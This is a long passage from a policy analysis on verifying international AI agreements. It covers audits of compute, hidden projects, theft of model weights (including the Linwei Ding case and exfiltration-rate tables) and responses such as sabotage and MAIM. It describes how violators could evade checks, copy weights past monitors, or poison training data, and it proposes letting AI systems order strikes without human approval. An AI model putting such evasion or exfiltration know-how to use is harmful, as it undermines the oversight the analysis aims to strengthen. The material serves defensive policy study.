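If 5% of the work is false, inspectors who test 45 random samples have a 90% chance of finding at least one false piece. If 1% is false, they need 230 samples for the same chance. This calculation assumes that they recognise every false piece they test, which is optimistic because an operator might construct records that pass a rerun even though the chips never did the work. Baker and colleagues list further tests to counter this, such as requiring the training data to be in a verifiably random order, but researchers have tried them only in limited experiments.

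The parties can choose the delay for most of these checks. Baker and colleagues give the examples of checking declarations every few months or every few days, and estimate that making a check several times faster costs about that many times more. If audits are on fixed dates every 90 days, a violator can start the day after one and finish the 29-day run two months before the next. If audits were unannounced but just as frequent on average, there would be a 28% chance of at least one falling within the run. Unannounced audits averaging one a week would raise that chance to 98%, at about 13 times the cost.

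Audits also have to happen before the operator deletes the data. Storing users' prompts costs very little, perhaps 0.01% of the cost of processing them, but the prompts may include medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues propose, as one safeguard, keeping such data for only a few days. Most of it would then be gone by the time of a quarterly audit.

Because an anomaly in the records is not yet convincing evidence, inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and perhaps demand more intrusive access. These steps could take days or weeks, so paying to make the first check a few hours faster would achieve little.

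### What governments could install now

Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort, possibly sooner. Separate devices that monitor the chips from outside might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them, prove that they contain nothing harmful and replace much of the existing stock of chips. Both routes also need a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where inspectors can test secret data without seeing it.

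Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews close to ready, though they question how reliable these would be against a small, loyal team. They think a determined government could get round the technical checks until much more research has been done. Engineers still need suitable sensors, tamper-proof cases and better ways to infer a cluster's past activity from its network traffic and power use. In early 2025 hardly anyone was working on most of these problems.

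The most ambitious option would make detection unnecessary by using chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive permission to continue. But security researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in commercial chips, and manufacturers can't repair many hardware flaws after production, so flawed chips might have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

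*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* looks at measures that governments could put in place within a year. Training a model requires heavy data traffic between racks of chips, while answering users' questions mostly requires sending text. Inspectors could therefore replace the fast cables between racks with ones about 4,000 times slower and let the site go on serving customers. A violator would then have to refit the site or find a way to train with less communication, which would lengthen the breakout time. According to the essay, the cable limits are practical but would hardly slow training unless governments combined them with stricter checks, which nobody had demonstrated when it was written. Its author later became more confident that at least some of those checks would work.

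### Permitted compute as "dry tinder"

Plan A lets monitored data centres keep growing while it holds back software. Davidson objects that this growth makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because anyone who controls the chips can then turn them to AI research at once.

In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes a software intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also keep publishing new algorithms that the agreement forbids them to run, and a violator could adopt all the accumulated algorithms immediately. More companies and countries would own enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion.

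The figures for later years are extrapolated far from a rough estimate. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times less compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Across that interval, a hundredfold increase in compute would shorten a year-long explosion to between six days and a month. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take the same time however many chips the researcher has. If such waiting made up 5% of the original year, the explosion would take about 32 days in 2033 and could never take less than 18 days.

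Even a month leaves little time to respond. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks and monitors needed two days on average to detect it, the response would have to work within about nine days of detection to have a 90% chance of stopping it in time.

Plan A proposes making a very fast response to violations possible. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. A government that detected a violation would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres, and the violator would presumably do the same.

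Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Mutual destruction deters nuclear war because each side is afraid to strike first, but here the same fear would discourage the victim of a violation from enforcing the agreement. To stop the violator from rebuilding quickly, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then might be most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country would keep some chips in storage, roughly in proportion to what it had before the agreement, so mutual destruction would increase America's advantage in compute from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

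Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the strikes without human approval. This would remove the delay but make false alarms catastrophic. If a system checked 1,000 sites a day and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, it would start a war by mistake about every three years.

### Limiting algorithms, capping chips or switching them off

Plan A limits algorithms instead of chips because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects. Davidson accepts that such leaks are a serious drawback of limiting chips instead. He also accepts that progress through compute is probably safer, because developers can get more ability from large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of from smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow.

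He still leans towards pausing chip production first and letting software advance slowly. Governments could then add data centres later if software turns out to be too dangerous, whereas if they built the data centres first, they would have to persuade the owners to demolish them. Leaks would matter less if developers favoured algorithms that work only at large scale or only on specialised chips. The AI Futures Project is open to a version of its plan that mainly limits compute, and thinks it might be easier to enforce.

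The choice depends partly on where detection is likely to be slow. Secret nuclear plants stayed hidden from inspectors for an average of five years, so it makes sense to keep useful algorithms away from hidden AI projects. But Plan A's way of doing this makes misuse of declared chips much faster. That is worthwhile only if monitors can detect misuse within days and governments will act on it almost as quickly. Neither is likely at present, which favours capping chips, at least until the checks have been shown to work.

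A cap on total compute is also simpler to verify. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would need only declarations of who owns the chips and a search for hidden ones, and could ignore what the chips compute. However, a cap restricts medical research and customer service along with dangerous training.

Switching chips off is more useful as an emergency measure. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could demand a pause at some or all of a country's declared clusters while they investigate a serious suspicion. A pause guarantees that no forbidden training continues there, and it gives governments time to study ambiguous evidence. It would be expensive, though, and a government that controls its own sites could refuse or switch the chips back on. Even if the chips stay off during the pause, the government could still use them for a later breakout.

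### Secrets and the speed of detection

Faster detection requires more frequent and more detailed information, which is also more useful to spies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Records of how it uses its chips could reveal how often a company runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is and how quickly the country could mobilise it. A rival could also store today's records and analyse them later with better AI.

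A government that fears spying may give inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

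Technology could ease the conflict by letting inspectors run their tests in the neutral data centre and learn only whether the operator had complied. Daley wants any such system to show the inspected country exactly what it collected, kept and disclosed, but says that nobody yet knows whether this would work against a hostile government. If the evidence was ambiguous, a yes or no would be of little use and inspectors would need to see more.

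Governments may therefore insist on slow verification. Harack and colleagues list the delay between an activity and its verification among the terms states would have to negotiate, since old information is less useful to a spy. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". With an agreed delay of 30 days, the 29-day run in the example would be over before inspectors saw the first record of it. That might be tolerable if a decisive capability were still four months away, but not if the violator had enough chips to reach it in two weeks.

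## Theft of model weights

Every violation described so far takes months or years of forbidden work. A thief who copies the weights of a finished model skips the training, the slow and conspicuous part. The thief also needs few chips before running the copy, so satellite searches and chip counts are unlikely to reveal the theft in advance.

A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. IAEA inspectors in Iran, by contrast, measured uranium and would have noticed a missing cylinder. Even if the police seize a computer holding the stolen weights, the developer can never be sure that no other copies exist.

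Breakout time still ends when the thief gains a dangerous capability by using the copied weights. But the theft itself can be prevented only earlier, before the copying finishes, which can happen within minutes.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the time an intruder spends inside a computer network before being discovered. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the median dwell time in cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-investigation business, worked on in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

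The figure of 122 days is probably the better guide to stolen weights. The overall median includes ransomware and other attacks meant to have an immediate effect, which victims soon notice. Someone who copies a model has no reason to reveal it. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median of 122 days implies a mean of 176 days, and one intruder in ten would still be hidden after 13 months. Some real intrusions last about that long, such as the malware on network equipment that Kutscher says went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so when they discover such an intruder they can no longer tell how the intruder got in or what was taken.

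None of these figures are for AI laboratories. Mandiant's cases came from more than 16 industries, and high-tech companies of all kinds made up only 17% of them. A laboratory may guard its weights much more closely than an ordinary company guards its files, but it also attracts more capable attackers. Dwell time covers the whole intrusion, including any weeks before the intruder reaches something valuable. Like the record of secret nuclear plants, the figures include only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered.

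### Nineteen months at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took technical documents rather than weights, but his case is useful because court records date nearly every step. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

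Google logged transfers out of its network, but the way Ding copied the files helped him avoid immediate detection. He spent almost five months of that year in China, where he helped raise money for a start-up that had offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company, and Google did not know about his involvement with either business.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

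Google discovered the main theft on about 29 December, three days after Ding resigned. It had just learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop and found the uploads in his network activity history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Surveillance footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The FBI carried out a search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

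The detection delay was 587 days from the first upload, almost five times Mandiant's median for espionage, and 241 days from the last upload in May. Ding's public appearance in Beijing led to the detection. The alarm in early December had gone off when he copied files, but Google accepted his explanation and he kept the other files he had taken. Google could reconstruct the theft only because it still had the records. If it had kept them for just 90 days, it would have found only the December upload.

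A judge later described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An intelligence service would presumably be more careful. On the other hand, the weights of a leading model take up far more space than the 14,000 pages Ding took, which probably fit into a few gigabytes, an amount that is easy to overlook in a large company's traffic.

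A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026, more than three and a half years after the first upload. On 1 September, a court sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction.

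### From minutes to months of copying

Files of model weights can run to terabytes, and somebody with unthrottled access could copy them easily, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out. The time needed is

t = 8M / b,

where M is the size of the model in bytes and b is the outbound rate that the thief can use, in bits per second. At 10 megabits a second, one terabyte takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

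If the median dwell time is m days and defenders respond immediately, their chance of finding the intruder before the copy is complete is 1 − 2^(−t/m), by the probability formula from the first section. The last two columns of the table show this chance for a five-terabyte model, using Mandiant's two medians.

| Outbound rate | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 5 TB | Chance of discovery in time, median 14 days | Chance of discovery in time, median 122 days |
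|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.6 days | 20% | 3% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 46 days | 90% | 23% |
| 1 megabit a second | 3 months | 15 months | over 99.9% | 93% |

A thief with a fast connection will probably finish copying the weights before anyone notices. Limiting the outbound rate gives defenders more time to find the intruder, although it doesn't make them better at detection. Against a spy with a median dwell time of 122 days, cutting the rate from 100 megabits a second to 1 raises the defenders' chance of success from 3% to 93%. Once defenders find the intruder, they can also respond faster than in any of the other cases, because they only have to cut a connection they control.

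The table probably understates the chance of discovery, because the intruder also risks discovery while searching for the weights, and a large transfer may itself raise an alarm. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression could help the thief by cutting the copying time from months to days. The calculation doesn't apply to an employee who carries the weights out of the building on a storage device.

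A developer can't limit its connection to a very low rate, because the connection also carries answers to customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that providers often have to move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. Five hundred gigabytes a day is about 46 megabits a second, so a limit of one megabit a second would block nearly all of that traffic. The developer therefore also needs to restrict how much of the permitted traffic a thief could use unnoticed.

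Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether outgoing answers are ones the model would really have produced. In a test on an open model with 30 billion parameters, this left a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic in which to hide stolen data. For a one-terabyte model at a site that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, they estimate that copying the weights would take about a day without the check and more than 200 days with it. At a median dwell time of 122 days, defenders would then have at least a 68% chance of finding the intruder before the copying was complete.

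That protection weakens as a service becomes more popular. If the same site sent out ten times as much data, the 200 days would shrink to 20. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that developers compress their models' answers. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could then set a tighter limit. The strictest limits would apply to the most capable models, which would send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model. The weaker model would write the full text for the customer. The limit would hold whatever method the thief uses, because it applies to all data leaving the building.

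### Which attackers the laboratories prepare for

A 2024 RAND Corporation report led by Sella Nevo defined five security levels for model weights, ranked by the attackers each could probably stop. Level one stops amateurs, and level two stops most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. Level three stops criminal syndicates and insiders. Level four stops most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, and level five could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

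According to AI Frontiers, level five would have to withstand attacks by the strongest organisations, which have 1,000 or more staff and can run operations for years. They might break into the network, recruit employees and tamper with hardware at the same time. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. He thought the strictest rules would affect only small groups, since most of a laboratory's staff don't need to read the full weights.

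Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights. Anthropic had also introduced preliminary limits on outbound traffic, which it expected to lower until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The protections most closely match level three in RAND's ranking.

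Rinberg's paper, which has a co-author at Anthropic, appeared six months later. It presents its check as a step from level three to level four and a basis for level five, so in late 2025 researchers were still developing some of the defenses needed to stop a state. An agreement between rival governments would need those defenses, since the most likely thief is the other side's intelligence service.

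### How many months a theft saves

A thief saves only the time it would have needed to get an equally good model another way. For a Chinese developer, that is roughly the lag behind the leading American companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, says that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Both figures are rough judgements rather than direct measurements. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so would-be thieves in other countries could get a model only a few months behind the frontier without theft.

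The time between the break-in and the first use of the copy reduces the saving:

months saved = lag − months from break-in to a working copy.

| Time from break-in to a working copy | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 40 days | 1.7 months | 4.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 4 months | nothing | 2 months | 5 months |
| 16 months | nothing | nothing | nothing |

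The 40 days allow a month to reach the weights, nine days to copy one terabyte at 10 megabits a second, and a day to start the model. With a median dwell time of 122 days, defenders would have about a 20% chance of finding the intruder within those 40 days. If they took 122 days, the thief would have been using the model for 82. After a delay as long as in Ding's case, the thief would have had the model for 18 months, and the model would be long out of date.

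The bottom row is an example of what Rinberg and colleagues call slow exfiltration, in which the copy may be worthless by the time it is complete. Outbound limits help both by giving defenders more time to find the thief and by making the copy more out of date when the theft is complete. AI time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest model can.

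A thief would save more time by taking a model that the developer had not yet released. If that model were three months ahead of the public ones, every saving based on a one-day theft would grow by three months. The theft could matter far more if the model were the first that could automate AI research, because progress might then accelerate.

Companies can also imitate a model without taking its weights. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Limits meant to keep terabytes of weights inside a data centre do little to prevent this, because the answers are the product the company sells. But the imitation usually performs significantly worse than the original,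 as Brown and colleagues point out. Parekh reports that Washington and the American laboratories are now trying to cut off distillation, smuggled chips and rented foreign chips. If they succeed, Chinese companies will fall further behind and have more to gain from stealing weights.

### Running the copy and improving it

A thief can run a stolen model on little hardware. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, and 16 leave some memory for the computation needed to run it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored site. A cap low enough to make training a strong model take years would therefore still let a thief run a stolen one-terabyte model, though a five-terabyte model would need at least 63 chips.

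One copy on 16 chips can answer many questions, but a thief needs a data centre to run enough copies to replace a laboratory's research staff or attack thousands of networks at once. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site is one of the largest data centres in China, and at 16 chips per copy it could run about 5,000 copies of a one-terabyte model.

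The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. The difference matters most when the thief tries to improve the stolen model. At the training speed assumed in earlier sections, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost a year at Horinger and less than four weeks at Colossus 2. Even if the thief knew how to train a successor, the victim could train several in the time the thief needed for one.

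China's disadvantage looks likely to last. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. But the Chinese government could use more than one site, and ChinaTalk estimated that the whole country had 2.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as much as Colossus 2. If the government took over companies' data centres, it could run the stolen model on a very large scale, though other countries would probably notice that the companies had lost their chips.

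Weights also don't include the developer's training data, software or experience of failed experiments, all of which would help a thief to build the next model. Ding's files, by contrast, explained how to build and run an AI supercomputer but contained no model. A thief with both weights and files like these would be in a much stronger position than a thief with only one or the other.

### Thieves inside and outside the agreement

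The savings in the table depend on everyone continuing to develop better models. If an agreement slowed or stopped development, a stolen model would stay close to the frontier for years, so even a theft that took 16 months could be worthwhile. Outbound limits would still give defenders time to find the intruder, but defenders could no longer rely on the model going out of date.

A government that had signed the agreement could hardly run the stolen copy in its declared data centres, because inspectors would be checking what the chips computed. It would need hidden chips, and the theft would save a small hidden project far more than a few months. A project with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute would need 15 years to match six months of the company's progress if research slows in proportion to compute, or almost three years if it slows with the square root of compute. The 100,000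 hidden H100-equivalents in the earlier example could run about 6,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. Stolen weights could therefore remove much of the long delay that makes a hidden project tolerable.

An agreement that limited only training would allow a party to run a stolen model, because running a model involves no training. Negotiators would have to forbid possession or use of another party's weights. They would also have to make sure that verification didn't make theft easier. Inspectors who repeat parts of a training run need saved copies of the model, and each saved copy is another set of weights to protect.

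An outsider, such as a government that never signed or a criminal group, has no declared data centres to avoid and no inspectors to deceive. A non-signatory with large data centres could use all of them at once. The parties could not accuse it of breaking an agreement it had never joined, so they would have to use their own laws, sanctions or force. But they might find it easier to cooperate, since neither would want a third country to have the model.

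Governments need to know which kind of thief they are dealing with to respond correctly, and proving a theft is much easier than proving who ordered it. The jury had convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Prosecutors fell short even after an FBI investigation, searches of his accounts and an 11-day trial. Other governments might accept less proof than an American criminal court, but they would probably face a better-hidden thief.

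A developer could discover an intruder long before there is enough evidence to convince the governments that have to respond. Developers could shorten this delay by putting a hidden watermark in the weights, which Brown and colleagues found to be a cheap and effective way to establish where a model came from. Investigators would still need to examine the suspected copy, and a government running it on hidden chips would not let them.

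## What late detection is still worth

By the time investigators prove who stole a model, the thief may have been using it for months. Even so, late detection would be worthless for AI agreements only if three things were all true: a violator reaches a decisive capability before the other parties can detect the violation and respond, nobody can undo the advantage afterwards, and evidence of a violation is useful only for interrupting it.

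### How much time each violation leaves

Breakout is faster than detection and response for some violations but not for others. The table uses estimates from the earlier sections. For theft, detection and response are too late once the thief has copied the weights.

| Violation | Time until it is too late | Typical detection delay | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden project that needs ten years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
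| Hidden project that starts after AI research is automated and uses its chips efficiently | 22 months | 5 years | none |
| Secret misuse of declared data centres | 5 to 18 months | 2 weeks | 4½ to 17½ months |
| The same in 2033, after Plan A's growth in compute | 2 weeks | 2 days | 12 days |
| Copying a five-terabyte model at 100 megabits a second | 4.6 days | 4 months | none |

Theft and the fastest hidden projects fit the premise, but slow hidden projects don't. Misuse of declared data centres doesn't either, if governments install checks that mostly don't exist yet. Twelve days might be enough if governments had already agreed on a response, but not if they still had to negotiate one.

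The time available also changes while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly keeps working, it needs 12 months to match the leader's frozen models. This is longer than its six-month lag because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

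However, both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a violation that starts a year into it needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would be in time at the start of the pause but not a year later. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months even at the start. Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the exact months mean little, but any agreement that lets compute grow while holding capabilities still will have this problem.

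### Advantages that rivals can undo

The case for an irreversible advantage appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the up-front cost. If π is 10%, the prize has to be at least nine times as large as the damage, so fear of retaliation restrains both sides. The paper argues that AGI removes this restraint because the first country to get it would dominate the second completely, leaving it nothing to retaliate with.

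The result depends on complete dominance, which is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent opponent. It also cites others who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

Gan's model also shows that a follower can gain a real lead and then lose it. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of the 36-month pause and nobody reacts until the pause ends. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after a year. But the leader is still first to reach the final milestone, an AI better than human experts in every field, and does so less than four months after restarting. The follower falls behind because its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same level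 of capability, and after overtaking the leader it has nobody left to copy.

The follower might use its lead before the leader restarts, so Gan's analysis of deterrence assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. An advantage is irreversible if the violator can quickly use it to gain control over its rivals, for instance by disabling their weapons or data centres. A few months' lead in general ability is not enough, and even stolen weights go out of date if the victim keeps improving its own models.

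### What a late finding can still do

Late findings can deter violations before they happen. Gan gives each outcome a value for a country deciding whether to cheat: 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and resumes development. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance p of timely detection satisfies

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which gives p of about 32%. With a 12-month window, an average detection delay of 31 months is enough. But anyone who cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe would want much better odds. The values are also illustrative. If successful cheating were worth 10 instead of 3.2, deterrence would need an 83% chance of timely detection and an average delay of less than seven months.

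Punishment can deter even if it comes after the violator has succeeded. In Gan's example, a late penalty of 0.7, about a fifth of the value of successful cheating, would remove the temptation to cheat even without timely detection, provided the violation was certain to be discovered eventually. If the chance of discovery were only 50%, the penalty would have to be twice as large. Late punishment works when the cheater is still exposed to trade restrictions, prosecution or the loss of its chips. It fails if the violator gains a decisive capability, because nobody could then impose the penalty. It also fails if governments prefer to forget the violation, as Iklé expected.

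A late finding can also stop a violation that is still under way. A forbidden model that helps criminals break into networks does more harm the longer they use it, and shutting it down prevents further harm. China's crackdown on CFC-11 came years late and still prevented most of the potential damage. Likewise, inspectors may find a hidden AI project after it has trained one forbidden model but before it has trained a more dangerous successor. Stopping the project becomes much harder once the weights have spread to other sites or the project can defend itself.

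Evidence of cheating also releases the honest parties from their limits. Suppose both sides begin with equally good models, the honest side stops, and the violator continues for D + R months, until the honest side restarts. If the honest side's research is then k times as fast as the violator's, it catches up after a further

(D + R) / (k − 1)

months. The table uses the two estimates of how much slower a hidden project with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute would be, and a third case in which the honest side is only twice as fast.

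| Cheating before the honest side restarts | 30 times as fast | 5.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 days | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| 2 years | 25 days | 5 months | 2 years |
| 5 years | 2 months | 13 months | 5 years |

Even evidence that arrives five years late could therefore be very useful against a small hidden project, but the honest side would never catch up with a violator its own size. If the United States broke an agreement while it held ten times as much compute as China, releasing China from its limits would achieve little. The formula also assumes steady progress, so it is too optimistic if the violator's AI systems have begun to speed up their own development.

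Restarting must also be a credible threat. In Gan's basic example, a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by resuming development and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it resumes. That assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race. With the scenario's figure of 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. This is a problem for any agreement to halt AI, because the governments most likely to sign are those most afraid of a race, which makes them the least able to threaten one.

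Finally, a discovery can expose the people who made the violation possible. Investigators could use the records of one hidden data centre to identify chip brokers, shell companies and contractors who also supply others. But exposing suppliers does little to stop a project that already has all its chips, or a government that makes its own. A discovery can also lead to stricter rules, as it did when the IAEA tightened its reporting rules for every country after Iraq's programme was found.

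### From evidence to action

The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets unusually short deadlines for disputes. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council then ordered an inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The process could take about six days plus the council's deliberations, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation alone.

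The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and an inspection would need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. But Scher and colleagues would let any single party take "Protective Actions" against a suspected developer of superintelligence, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first, though a party could skip them in an emergency.

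A party taking such action would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards. Under this draft, a suspicious government could need its rival's permission to inspect a building but could bomb it without permission. Letting the accused party block a strike would defeat the purpose of allowing strikes, so the better fix would be to allow inspections without that party's consent.

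Sanctions are the slowest response. The UN sanctioned Iran for nine years before the 2015 deal, and a government that already has a working data centre could train AI models for a year without buying anything. Sanctions are more useful against a hidden project that still needs chips or spare parts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that without a way to switch off each other's chips, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter less to a government that expects to dominate everyone else.

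Cyber sabotage can begin as soon as someone has access to the target, but gaining that access may take years. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Destroying 11% of the chips at the start of a 12-month AI project would delay it by about six weeks if its speed is proportional to its compute. Corrupting a training run may achieve even less, because the developer can return to the last saved copy of the model.

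Military strikes are quick once a government decides on them. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Attackers can take a whole site offline by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling equipment, without hitting the chips. The operator could then repair the site or move the surviving chips.

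Suppose a strike destroys 90% of an AI project's chips six months into a 12-month effort. The remaining six months of work would take five years if speed is proportional to compute, or 19 months if it is proportional to the square root of compute. Either delay would leave time for diplomacy. But an attacker must know where most of the chips are, and a strike on a nuclear power could start a war. Surviving chips could also disappear from view, as Iran's uranium did.

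Slow responses also shorten the life of an agreement. In Gan's example, each side has reason to keep paying for monitoring until about month 19 of the pause. Each month the leader takes to restart after an alarm makes that date about four months earlier.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should prepare the response in advance. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, a government that bids for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to deny the violator the capability.

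A government would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as poisoning training data, corrupting weights or interfering with cooling and power. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to deter each other in this way without an agreement, but think that governments need to work to keep that deterrence stable. They suggest building data centres far from cities and allowing mutual observation modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory. They also hope that AI could eventually carry out inspections without revealing secrets.

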